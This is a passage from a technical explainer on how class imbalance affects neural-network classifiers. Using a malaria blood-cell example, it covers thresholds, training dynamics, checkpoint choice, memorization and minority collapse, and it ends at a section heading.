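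Class imbalance itself can damage the ranking. Buda and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on equal numbers from each class. With balanced training data, the AUROC averaged over the classes was 99.5%. It fell to 90–91% when 900 of the classes each had a hundredth as many training images as each of the other 100. The imbalanced training set was also about a tenth of the original size, so part of the drop may come from having fewer examples. Adjusting the threshold improved accuracy in their experiments on smaller images, but they point out that it doesn't improve the classifier's ability to tell classes apart.

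The gain from a better threshold varies widely. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, trained four kinds of classifier on 45 tasks, 30 of them synthetic and most of the others small standard datasets such as handwritten digits. For each one, Musayev chose a threshold on validation data and measured how much it raised F1 on test data compared with a threshold of 0.5. There was no gain at imbalance ratios below 5 to 1. The average gain was 0.12 between 15 and 40 to 1, 0.10 between 40 and 100 to 1, and only 0.04 above that. Musayev suspects that the gain shrinks at extreme ratios because the validation sets contain too few positives to set the threshold reliably. In the two-curve example, at 49 to 1, the best threshold raises F1 by 0.13, compared with Musayev's average of 0.10 for that range.

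The gain from a new threshold on one dataset is a poor guide to the gain on another. On a widely used set of credit-card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent, a new threshold did not improve a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Across the 45 tasks, however, random forests gained 0.10 on average, more than any other kind of classifier that Musayev tested. The data were mostly synthetic, so these results are little help in predicting the size of the gain on blood smears, but they are a good reason to measure it there.

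### One threshold, several groups

A threshold that suits the whole validation set can be wrong for a group of patients within it. If one group's scores are higher overall, that group can have the same AUROC as the others but a higher sensitivity and more false alarms. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each with one threshold for all patients. Within each of two hospitals, none of the classifiers had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But the false alarm rate differed significantly in 107 of them at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6.

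They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining. The same advice applies to blood smears from several clinics, because differences in staining may raise or lower all of a clinic's scores. An uninfected cell belongs to no parasite stage, so to compare stages, a developer can draw one curve per stage, using the infected cells of that stage and all the uninfected cells. If sensitivity for schizonts is far below that for the other stages at the tolerable false alarm rate, the classifier ranks schizonts poorly against uninfected cells, and lowering the shared threshold enough to catch them would cause false alarms on every slide.

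### When the argument fails

The derivation assumes that the logit equals the log-likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds of the training set. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that this assumption cannot be met in practice, and that removing the prior from the logits requires at least perfect calibration on the training distribution.

If a model is poorly calibrated, a threshold that is right for true probabilities can be wrong for the model's outputs. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) has an example with a threshold of one third, the best choice if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. A case with a true probability of 0.40 should count as positive, but an overconfident model that triples every logit gives it 0.23, so it is missed even at this lower threshold.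 In the two-curve example, tripling the logits would not change any classifications at a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.15 would find 51 infected cells instead of 95.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network's effective prior, the class shares implied by its predictions, can differ from the class frequencies in its training set. If the two differ, subtracting the constant −3.89 from every logit would correct too much or too little.

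Neither problem invalidates the measurement on the ROC curve. Tripling the logits or adding a constant to them doesn't change the order of the cells, so a threshold read from the validation curve still gives the intended false alarm rate. A calibration check doesn't replace this measurement. Musayev tested whether calibration error on validation data predicted the gain from a new threshold and found almost no correlation (−0.09).

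Overfitting is more serious because it changes the order in which the scores rank the images. The correction for the prior assumes that the images of a class look alike in training and in use, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that this is hard to achieve for classes with few examples. A network that has memorized its 200 infected cells can give them very high logits but score new infected cells much lower, some below healthy cells. On validation data, much of this appears as ranking loss, although overfitting can also shift the boundary between the classes and add to the gap at 0.5.

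A classifier can also show a large threshold loss because it has not finished training. Suppose the constant in its logit has already reached −3.89 but the classifier has learned only half of the log-likelihood ratio, so that z = s − 1 − 3.89. It ranks the cells in the same order as before, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But the logit now crosses 0 at s = 4.89, so the classifier finds fewer than one of the 200 infected cells at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would recover the same 95 cells at a false alarm rate of 1.9%, but further training would also close part of the gap without a change in threshold. This classifier and a fully trained one have the same ROC curve, so the developer has to compare the sensitivity at 0.5 at several points during training to tell them apart.

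## Tracking each class during training

Two classifiers with the same ROC curve can be at different stages of training, and a developer can see which stage each has reached by tracking each class separately during training. Most training programs print one loss and one accuracy for all images. With 49 uninfected cells for every infected one, both numbers mainly reflect performance on the uninfected cells, and both can improve while the classifier gets worse at finding parasites.

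### When a training step raises the loss on infected cells

The gradient is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. Because the average loss is a sum over images, the gradient is also a sum of two per-class gradients, g₊ from the infected cells and g₋ from the uninfected ones. With a learning rate η, the step is

−η (g₊ + g₋)

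If the step is small, it changes the infected cells' part of the loss by

−η (‖g₊‖² + ‖g₊‖ ‖g₋‖ cos α)

where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient and α is the angle between the two. The first term always lowers the loss on infected cells. The second raises it if the gradients point more than 90° apart, and it outweighs the first when

cos α < −‖g₊‖ / ‖g₋‖

Early in training, an infected cell and an uninfected cell contribute gradients of similar size. The ratio on the right is then about 1/49, so any angle beyond about 91° raises the loss on infected cells. The loss on uninfected cells would rise only if the cosine were below −49, which is impossible.

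At the start of training, the gradients of the two classes normally point in nearly opposite directions. Infected and uninfected cells have similar pixel values, since a parasite covers only part of the cell, but in logistic regression the difference p − y that multiplies those values has opposite signs for the two classes.

The simplest program gives every cell the same probability p. It has only one adjustable number, so its two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The table shows what happens as training lowers p from 0.5 to the prevalence.

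| p | Loss per infected cell | Loss per uninfected cell | Average loss | ‖g₊‖ / ‖g₋‖ | Angle beyond which a step raises the infected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/49 | 91° |
| 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1/30 | 92° |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1/5.4 | 101° |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | none |

The loss per infected cell grows more than fivefold while the average loss falls. In the last row the two gradients are equal in magnitude. From that point, the uninfected cells no longer outweigh the infected ones, and a real network can start to learn what parasites look like.

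### The minority initial drop

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, derived this angle condition and named the early loss of recall the minority initial drop. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs, by training a small convolutional network on 30,000 pictures of animals and 500 of vehicles, a 60-to-1 ratio. The test set had 600 pictures of each. Every training step used the whole training set, so random sampling of images had no effect.

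Within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), recall rose to 100% on animals and fell to zero on vehicles. Francazi and colleagues then tried a variant that divides each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two. This gives both classes equal influence on the update, so a small enough step lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposite. The variant eliminated the drop in vehicle recall, and after about 200 epochs it had passed the best result that ordinary training reached in 3,500.

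| Training on 30,000 animals and 500 vehicles | Steps to 70% balanced accuracy | Best balanced accuracy in 3,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | about 2,200 | 73.3% |
| Each class's gradient scaled to equal length | 122 | 87.6% |

If the ordinary classifier recognized nearly every animal, a balanced accuracy of 73.3% means that it found a little under half of the vehicles.

How fast the delay grows with the imbalance is less certain. Francazi and colleagues expect it to be proportional to the imbalance ratio, because the majority gradient must shrink by about that factor before the minority gradient has much influence. Their results are consistent with this. On trucks and cars at 7 to 1, ordinary training needed 272 steps to reach 70%, and the other experiment, with a ratio 8.6 times as high, took 8 times as long. But the images and the learning rates also differed between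 the two experiments.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyzes a simplified network in which learning to tell rare classes from one another takes longer than learning to tell common classes apart, by a factor equal to the square root of the imbalance ratio. At a ratio of 49 to 1, it takes 7 times as long. The paper also describes a real network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. That network separated the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. A malaria classifier that has to name the parasite's stage may likewise learn to find parasites well before it can tell a schizont from a gametocyte.

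Mustapha and colleagues trained networks on 30 imbalanced tabular datasets and found that recall on the minority class usually, but not always, fell to 0% in the early epochs. In one exception, the ratio was 110 to 1, but the two classes were well separated and the network learned them at the same rate. The number of minority examples also mattered. Recall fell on a dataset with a ratio of 36 to 1 and only 7 minority examples, but not on a mammography dataset with a ratio of 42 to 1. Class imbalance affects training through the lengths and directions of the gradients, so the ratio alone is not enough to predict how a particular run will go.

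### Class frequencies come first

The program with a single probability turns out to be a fair picture of how real networks start. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved that a simple kind of network, one with only linear layers and an adjustable constant called a bias term, first learns the best answer that ignores the input. That answer is the average label, or 0.02 in the running example. Convolutional networks trained on digits, everyday photographs and faces went through the same phase. (So did human volunteers who learned a similar task over three days.)

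Every image affects the bias term, whatever it shows, so the term changes quickly during training. Removing the bias terms from a convolutional network didn't remove the phase in which it drifts toward predicting the average label, because images have a lot in common and any weight that responds to the common part can act as a bias. When Rubruck and colleagues placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that different digits shared no pixels, a network without bias terms no longer drifted toward the average label. Cropped blood cells are far more alike than handwritten digits, so a malaria classifier probably goes through this phase too. When the classes are the same size, the phase is harmless because the average label is 0.5, which favors neither class.

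Large untrained networks tend to give high probabilities to a few classes and almost none to the rest, according to *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025). An untrained malaria classifier may therefore call nearly every cell infected or nearly none. If sensitivity falls from 100% in the first few training steps, it may only mean that the random starting weights favored "infected".

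*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about where the majority class steers training. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. At most points, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. The exceptions all lie in small balls around the points where the gradient of the majority's loss is zero. The radius of each ball is at most 2τ/δ, where τ is an upper bound on the slope and curvature of the minority's part of the loss and δ is the smallest curvature of the majority's part near those points. Fewer minority examples mean a smaller τ and smaller balls, and in a space with millions of dimensions the balls take up almost no volume.

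A run that starts from random weights therefore almost certainly begins by fitting the majority class. Only inside the balls can training favor the minority class when the two classes conflict, and a small step there never raises the minority's loss. But the gradients inside the balls are tiny, so crossing them takes many steps. For example, if the loss has a maximum curvature of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, covering 99% of the distance from the majority's solution to the one that fits all the data takes at least about 460 steps.

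A step outside the balls can lower both losses, depending on the angle between the gradients, so the theorem does not imply that the minority's loss always rises there. The proof requires the majority's loss to curve in every direction near its solutions, which may not hold for a large network unless training penalizes large weights.

Bachoc and colleagues measured how long a rare class can take to catch up. They cut one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to 50 images and left the others at 5,000 each. After the smallest network reached 90% overall accuracy on the training images, it needed 4.5 times as much training as it had already done to reach 90% on the rare class as well. The largest network needed a further 1.45 times as much. When the reduced class had 4,000 images, there was no delay.

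### Small batches

Each training step updates the model's weights using a batch, a small random sample of the training images. At a prevalence of 2%, 52% of batches of 32 cells contain no infected cell (0.98³²), so those steps update the weights using only uninfected cells. Another 34% of batches contain exactly one infected cell, and 13% contain two or more.

When an infected cell does appear, its gradient is an unreliable guide. It reflects what parasites have in common, but also that cell's stain, its position in the crop and the stage of its parasite. Averaging over many cells would cancel these peculiarities. Francazi and colleagues call the resulting error directional noise. If a batch contains n images of a class, the cosine of the angle between their average gradient and the average gradient of the whole class is roughly

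1 − v / (2n ‖g‖²)

where g is the average gradient of the whole class and v measures how much single images scatter around it, at right angles to it. The shortfall from 1 is inversely proportional to n, so with equal scatter it is 49 times as large for infected cells as for uninfected ones. (The formula is an approximation for larger n and is only a rough guide when n is 1.)

Scaling the two gradients to equal length does not fix this, because it makes a single infected cell's gradient as long as that of 31 uninfected cells but leaves it pointing the wrong way. In the truck and car experiment, the initial drop came back when Francazi and colleagues used scaled gradients with small batches. It disappeared when they also corrected for the misalignment, or when they repeated minority images (oversampling) so that each batch was half trucks and half cars.

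Training batches often contain no examples of rare parasite stages. In the training split of BBBC041, 94% of random batches of 32 cells would contain no gametocyte. The calculation is different for a program that trains on whole microscope images, because the cells in each batch then come from only a few images. Schizonts appear in 166 of the dataset's 1,328 images, so 34% of random batches of eight images would contain none.

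*Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023) reports that highly imbalanced data tended to benefit from smaller batches, even though these often contained no minority images. The suggested reason is that small batches make it harder for a network to overfit the majority class. Larger batches include rare cases more reliably, but at a prevalence of 2%, a batch needs 149 cells to have a 95% chance of including an infected one. Different batch sizes are therefore worth testing, with sensitivity as the measure.

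The rule for updating the weights also affects how quickly a network learns rare classes. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that under plain gradient descent the loss falls more slowly on rare classes than on common ones. Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, was less sensitive to this problem, and the same held for image classifiers. But the networks that Mustapha and colleagues and Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained with Adam still learned the minority late.

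### Per-class losses in medical data

The same split between classes occurs in medical data. In *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 100 photographs of retinas, 25 of them with diabetic eye disease. The overall validation loss fell because the loss on healthy retinas dropped quickly, even though the loss on diseased ones rose. This happened with only 3 healthy retinas for each diseased one. With 49 uninfected cells for each infected one, a fall of 0.1 in the loss per uninfected cell could hide a rise of up to 4.9 in the loss per infected cell.

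Accuracy was also a poor guide to the effect of class imbalance. Zuo and colleagues got 71.9% accuracy when they trained on 50 healthy and 50 diseased retinas and 73.2% when they trained on the imbalanced set, a difference well within the variation between runs. The F1 score averaged over the two classes was 0.62 with balanced training and 0.57 with imbalanced training.

Zuo and colleagues call the gap between the two classes' losses class loss inequality. A gap doesn't prove that imbalance is the cause, because some runs on the balanced set also had a large gap, depending on the random starting weights. They attribute the gaps in those runs to features that help to recognize only one of the classes.

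In another of their experiments, a network trained to detect depression from speech never got past the first phase. The training set had 31 people with depression and 76 without. The network labeled everyone as not depressed and so was about 70% accurate on the training data.

### What to log and which checkpoint to keep

A developer can catch these failures with a few extra lines in the training log.

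1. Before the first step, several times during the first epoch and once per epoch after that, record the recall and average loss of each class. Do this for the validation set and for a fixed sample of the training set. If the labels include parasite stages, record each stage too.
2. Record the sensitivity at the tolerable false alarm rate as well as at a threshold of 0.5.
3. Count the infected cells in each batch, and the patients they come from.
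4. Save the weights after every epoch. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

Both sensitivities are needed because the one at 0.5 can rise while the ROC curve stays the same. In the example with two bell curves, the classifier finds 0.2% of infected cells at that threshold when it is half-trained, 6% once it has learned three quarters of the log-likelihood ratio, and 17% at the end of training. A rise like this on a validation set, with no change in the ROC curve, means the classifier is still moving out of the class-frequency phase.

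Many training programs stop when a chosen measure has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, and keep the checkpoint with the best value. Accuracy is a dangerous measure to use for this. *ReclAIm* (2025) describes a retraining system for medical image classifiers that uses validation accuracy both to stop training and to save the best model, although users can turn the stopping off. In the blood-cell example, a network that labels every cell uninfected after the first epoch has 98% accuracy. If accuracy does not improve during the patience period, training ends and the saved classifier detects no parasites. Even if training continues, classifier B, which detects 95% of infected cells, would not replace it because its accuracy is only 97.0%.

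Bachoc and colleagues measured the effect of the stopping rule on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 in which about 3% of images belonged to the minority class. Training until overall accuracy on the training images passed 99% took 100 epochs. At that point, a third of the minority images could still be misclassified, and the minority's loss was much higher than at the end of longer runs. Training until accuracy on the minority passed 99% took 140 epochs, or 600 when training started from a deliberately unfavorable point, a solution fitted only to the majority.

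Total validation loss can be misleading. Early in training, it falls while the loss on infected cells rises. Later, it can rise because of a few mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, even as it improves on the other cells.

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint on 26 tabular datasets and two collections of everyday photographs. No criterion was best everywhere. After training for a fixed length, picking the checkpoint with the best validation score on the measure of interest often worked as well as, or better than, picking the one with the lowest loss. Using the same measure to decide when to stop training could give worse results, because a temporary standstill ended the run before the model reached its best checkpoint. The initial drop is such a standstill, and on blood smears it may last for many epochs.

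It is safer to train for a fixed, generous number of epochs and then choose the checkpoint with the highest validation sensitivity at the tolerable false alarm rate. With only 20 infected cells in the validation set, the best score among 100 checkpoints will be partly due to luck. Averaging over neighboring epochs reduces this problem, but the final estimate of sensitivity still has to come from patients not used for training or validation.

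### Does the delay leave lasting damage?

There is evidence both that the late start only delays learning and that it leaves the classifier permanently worse. In the first case, the remedy is to train longer. In the second, the developer has to prevent the initial drop.

In the network model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, ordinary training and training that gives the minority class extra weight reach the same solution but learn in a different order. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, reach a similar conclusion for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. Class imbalance shifts the boundary early in training, but later only the examples closest to it, the support vectors, determine its position. The early shift fades if the support vectors are balanced between the classes, but the boundary stays misplaced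 for far longer if one class has many more of them. This would make the number of borderline cells in each class matter more in the end than the total number of cells in each class.

Both arguments are limited. Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe how a network fits its training images, which doesn't show how well it recognizes new ones. Vedantam and colleagues assume that a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, which is unlikely for blood cells because of faint parasites and specks of stain.

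Mustapha and colleagues hold the opposite view. Their networks eventually recognized every minority example in the training data, but on the test data, recall stayed lower for the minority class than for the majority. They conclude that the network learns the minority class late and only by overfitting it. The comparison cannot show that the delay caused the lower recall, because a network would generalize poorly from very few examples even if it learned them from the first step.

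The experiments of Francazi and colleagues come closer to a fair test because they used the same images in every run. On the animals and vehicles, ordinary training with small batches reached 81% balanced accuracy within 80,000 steps, while training with evenly split batches and scaled gradients reached 94%. A late start alone hardly explains this gap, since ordinary training had passed 70% after about 1,540 steps and the gap remained in a run 50 times as long. Threshold loss may explain part of it. The ordinary network was trained on imbalanced data and tested on a balanced set, so its logits carried a constant of about −4.1 that lowered recall on vehicles at the default threshold. Comparing ROC curves would show how much of the gap a new threshold could close.

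Theory also gives a reason to expect permanent harm when several classes are rare. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) describes minority collapse, in which a network's final layer can no longer tell the rare classes apart. The total training error stays very small because those classes contribute so few images. In this model the collapse is part of the best solution, so more training would not undo it. Minority collapse could make a classifier confuse schizonts with gametocytes, but it does not apply to a classifier with only two classes, which has no second rare class.

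There is good evidence that longer training closes the gap on training images, but only weak evidence that it does so on new ones. A developer can test this by training the same network twice for the same number of steps, once on ordinary batches and once on batches split evenly between the classes, and comparing validation sensitivity at the same false alarm rate. If the two sensitivities match by the end, the ordinary batches only delayed learning. If the ordinary run still has lower validation sensitivity, but its sensitivity on the training cells is also low and rising, it needs more epochs. If both runs find nearly every infected cell in the training set but miss many in the validation set, more training is unlikely to help, and the classifier may have memorized its 200 infected training cells.

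## Checking whether the model has learned the rare class or memorized it

A classifier that finds all 200 infected cells in its training set may have learned what parasites look like, or it may only recognize those 200 cells. Training accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer can compare the classifier's logits on training cells with its logits on new cells, one class at a time. If the classifier has memorized the infected cells, training on smaller sets that vary the number of infected cells and the imbalance ratio independently helps to find the cause.

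### Why perfect training accuracy proves little

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer draws a flat boundary through the space of those features. The more features there are, the easier it is to find a boundary that separates the classes. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one flat surface. A network with 512 features could therefore separate 513 cells perfectly even if their labels were random.

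With real labels, the boundary depends partly on true signs of infection and partly on chance features of the training cells, such as a speck of stain beside one parasite. These chance features help the model classify the training cells but not new ones. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why relying on them harms the minority class more.

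In this theoretical model, the features of each class follow a d-dimensional normal distribution. The two distributions have the same spread and are centered at μ and −μ, so the length ‖μ‖ measures how strongly the classes differ. The number of training examples is comparable to the number of features. The classifier is a support vector machine, which picks the flat boundary with the widest margin, or distance to the nearest training example. If a flat boundary can separate the training data, logistic regression approaches the same boundary after enough training, so the theory also describes the last layer of a network whose features stay fixed.

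A logit in this model is a cell's distance from the boundary, measured in standard deviations of one class. For new cells, the logits of each class follow an ordinary bell curve. For training cells, the curve is the same except that every logit short of the margin κ has moved out to it:

training logit of an infected cell = max(κ, z)

training logit of an uninfected cell = min(−κ, z)

Here z is drawn from the bell curve for new cells of that class. A histogram of training logits therefore looks like a bell curve with one side cut off and a spike at the margin.

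The classifier can move the logits of its training cells only so far, because the average squared move cannot exceed a limit that rises with the number of features per example. When infected cells are few, moving them a long way adds little to this average, so the boundary with the widest margin lies close to the infected class. The equations also imply that the total distance moved is the same for both classes, so with 49 uninfected cells for each infected one, the average infected training cell moves 49 times as far as the average uninfected one.

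### What the shift costs on new cells

Two numbers determine the errors on new cells. The signal s is ‖μ‖ multiplied by ρ, the cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the true direction from one class to the other. The offset b is the constant term in the logit, which is negative when the boundary has moved toward the infected class. If Φ(t) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below t, then

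share of infected cells missed = Φ(−s − b)

share of uninfected cells flagged = Φ(−s + b)

With a signal of 1.2 and an offset of −0.8, the classifier misses 34% of infected cells and flags 2% of uninfected ones. Removing the offset brings both error rates to 11.5%. On 200 infected and 9,800 uninfected cells, this would cut missed cells from 69 to 23 but raise false alarms from 223 to 1,128.

Solving the equations backward shows that such a classifier could come from a training set with about nine uninfected cells for each infected one, 2.7 examples per feature and a true signal ‖μ‖ of 1.7. Training on that set would move 73% of the infected cells out to the margin but only 16% of the uninfected ones. Every training cell would be on the correct side of the decision boundary, including the kinds of infected cell that the classifier misses a third of the time when they are new.

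Removing the offset eliminates the threshold loss it causes, but the error is still 11.5% because the classifier fitted chance variation in the training cells, which put its direction off by 45 degrees (ρ is 0.70). This causes ranking loss, with an AUROC of 0.96 instead of the 0.99 that the true direction would give. The true direction would also reduce the error to 4.4% for each class.

### Simulations and frozen image features

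Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples, 15% of them from the minority class, with 4,000 features and a true signal of 1.75. The classifier got every training example right, and training had moved more than half of the minority examples to the margin. For these settings, the equations give error rates on new data of about 25% for the minority class and 3% for the majority class.

They also ran simulations with 100 examples and 200 features. As the minority share shrank toward zero, the minority error rose toward 100% and the majority error fell toward zero. Choosing the best offset made the two errors equal, but according to the theory, this shared error also rises as the minority share falls. These simulations cannot separate the effect of the class ratio from the effect of having few minority examples, since a 5% share of 100 examples is only five.

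The test on real images used a network pretrained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with every layer frozen except the last. A new last layer was trained to tell dogs from deer, using 555 images of which about 55 showed deer. With 512 features per image, the layer could easily separate the training images perfectly. The training logits again looked like bell curves cut off at a margin, while the logits of new images formed full bell curves, with the deer curve closer to the boundary. The same pattern appeared in movie reviews, where the minority class made up 2% of the data, and in measurements of gene activity in blood cells, where it made up 20%.

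Developers of medical classifiers also often retrain the last layer of an existing network. But the CIFAR-10 network had learned its features from a balanced set that contained thousands of deer. A network that has to learn its features from 200 infected cells could overfit in its earlier layers too, and the theory does not cover that case. For more than two classes, the theory is only a conjecture, supported by a simulation and one experiment with three kinds of image.

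The distortion is milder when the training set is too large for any flat boundary to separate the classes. Training then shifts the logits smoothly instead of cutting off part of their distribution, and the gap between training cells and new cells shrinks as the number of examples per feature grows.

### When a correction can help

One way to counter the shift is to require a wider margin for infected cells than for uninfected ones, τ times as wide. Lyu and colleagues proved that in their linear model this changes the offset but not the direction:

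new offset = old offset + κ (τ − 1) / (τ + 1)

In the example above, κ is 1, so a τ of 9 removes the offset of −0.8. When the features are frozen, only the offset changes, so a developer could get the same result by moving the decision threshold. If the network is still learning its features, rebalancing can change those too, so the two methods may give different results.

The researchers also asked when such a correction is enough for data with very few minority examples and far more total examples than features. They found three regimes, which depend on three growth rates in their notation, but the conditions reduce to comparing the number of infected training cells, the number of features d and the true signal ‖μ‖ (assumed to be large).

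| Infected training cells | Without a correction | With a suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| More than d / ‖μ‖² | Both errors near zero | Both errors near zero |
| Between d / ‖μ‖⁴ and d / ‖μ‖² | Nearly all infected cells missed | Both errors near zero |
| Fewer than d / ‖μ‖⁴ | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

With 10,000 features and a ‖μ‖² of 10, for example, the limits are 1,000 and 100 infected cells. These limits don't depend on the imbalance ratio. Once uninfected cells are plentiful, the number of infected cells determines whether a correction is unnecessary, decisive or useless.

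These boundaries are exact only as d becomes very large, so real classifiers will not switch abruptly from one regime to the next. A simulation with 2,000 features and about 4,300 examples showed all three regimes. For its settings, the boundaries are at roughly 205 and 21 minority examples. Nobody knows ‖μ‖ for a real set of blood cells in advance, so a developer has to find the regime by experiment instead of looking it up in the table.

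### Minority collapse

A classifier that also names the parasite's stage can fail through minority collapse, which the section on training mentions. Its last layer has a list of weights, called an output vector, for each class. The layer scores a class by taking the dot product of its output vector and the image's features, then adding a constant if the network uses one. If the vectors for schizonts and gametocytes become identical, the difference between their scores is the same for every image, so the classifier can't tell the two stages apart.

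In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues studied a simplified network in which each image's features can take any values within a limit on their overall size. When all classes are equally common, training spreads the classes' output vectors as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two vectors is then −0.11, an angle of 96 degrees. When some classes are rarer, the common ones dominate the average loss, and spreading their vectors further apart lowers it more than keeping the rare classes' vectors apart. The rare vectors therefore move closer together, and in the numerical solutions they merge completely (cosine 1) at a finite imbalance ratio.

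Fang and colleagues then looked for the collapse in real networks. They made three, five or seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes common and the rest rare. Each common class kept its 5,000 training images, and each rare class kept 5,000 divided by the imbalance ratio. They trained two standard convolutional networks for 350 epochs at a range of ratios and measured the average cosine between the output vectors of the rare classes. The cosine reached 1 at a ratio close to the one the simplified model had predicted. The collapse occurred at lower ratios when there were more common classes or when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was stronger.

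Some of these ratios were extreme. One of the networks, ResNet18, collapsed with seven common classes at a ratio of 5,000 to 1, which leaves a single image in each rare class. By comparison, uninfected cells outnumber gametocytes 537 to 1 in the training split of BBBC041. A blood-smear classifier also has one common class and several rare ones, so it should collapse at a higher ratio than a classifier with many common classes.

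Minority collapse needs at least two minority classes, so it can affect a classifier for parasite stages or for several rare skin lesions, but it cannot explain why a two-class classifier misses infected cells.

Later work supports the basic result. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) derives the exact ratio at which the collapse begins in a similar model. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) extends the proof to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar features. The proof covers one common class and several equally rare ones, much like a blood smear with several parasite stages. If the common class makes up a large enough share of the data, the features of all the rare classes merge into a single point.

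At moderate ratios, the vectors shift without merging. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, trained ResNet18 on a version of CIFAR-10 whose class sizes fell gradually, with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. With the ordinary average loss, the cosines between the vectors ranged from about −0.3 for the most common classes to about 0.1 for the rarest. When they averaged the loss within each class first and then over the classes, all the cosines were close to −0.11. These runs used no weight decay, and its absence may have helped to prevent a full collapse. Even with well-spread vectors, a network may fail to recognize new images of a rare class, because it can separate a handful of training images perfectly by memorizing them.

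The check takes a few lines of code. For a network with five classes (uninfected cells and four parasite stages), the cosine between any two output vectors would be −0.25 after balanced training. A cosine near 1 between the schizont and gametocyte vectors is a warning. The developer should then check how the network labels the schizonts and gametocytes in its own training set. If it confuses them there, the classes have probably collapsed. If it confuses only new ones, memorization is the more likely cause. In a two-class network, the cosine between the output vectors cannot be used to detect memorization.

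### Comparing training and validation logits

A developer can check a two-class network for memorization by plotting four histograms of its logits, one each for infected and uninfected cells in the training set and in the validation set. Each of the three causes of missed cases produces a different pattern in the histograms.

| Main cause of the misses | Infected training cells | Infected validation cells |
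|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Many below 0, no longer rising with training | Same as in training |
| Unfinished training | Many below 0, still rising | Same as in training |
| Too few examples | Nearly all well above 0 | Much lower, many below 0 |

In all three cases, uninfected cells usually have similar logits in the two sets. If their logits differ too, the whole network may be overfitting, or the validation images may come from slides with a different stain.

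Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker (2021), in *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation*, found the pattern for too few examples in networks that label each point of a medical scan as healthy or diseased, a task called segmentation. With fewer training scans, the logits of tumor points in new scans moved toward the decision boundary and often across it, while those of background points stayed where they were. In kidney scans, the logits of the rarest class, tumors, shifted the most. The researchers think this happens because a network can use some of its filters to memorize a few tumors, and those filters respond weakly to new ones. The background appears in thousands of variations, so the network needs general filters for it.

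The validation logits also give a rough estimate of the signal and the offset. If the infected cells have a mean logit of m₊, the uninfected cells have a mean of m₋, and both have a standard deviation of σ, then

s = (m₊ − m₋) / 2σ  and  b = (m₊ + m₋) / 2σ

With means of 1 and −5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the signal is 1.2 and the offset is −0.8, as in the earlier example. The estimate assumes two bell curves of equal width, so it is worth checking against the measured errors. If the actual distributions have long tails or several peaks, the ROC curve is more reliable.

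To keep the comparison fair, the developer should calculate all the logits with the same saved weights and without the random rotations or other alterations used in training. The developer should judge memorization by the gap between the logits of training and validation cells of the same class, relative to the spread of those logits. The size of the training logits alone is not evidence of memorization, because logits keep growing as long as training continues on data that the network can separate.

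Infected cells outside the training set can get lower logits because the network has memorized its training cells or because patients differ. To tell which, a developer can hold out some infected cells from the training patients and compare the logits for training cells, held-out cells, and cells from new patients. If the logits drop between the first two groups, the network has memorized individual cells. If they drop only for new patients, it has learned to find parasites on the training patients' slides, and adding a few slides from new patients will help more than adding cells from those same slides.

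### Scarcity or ratio

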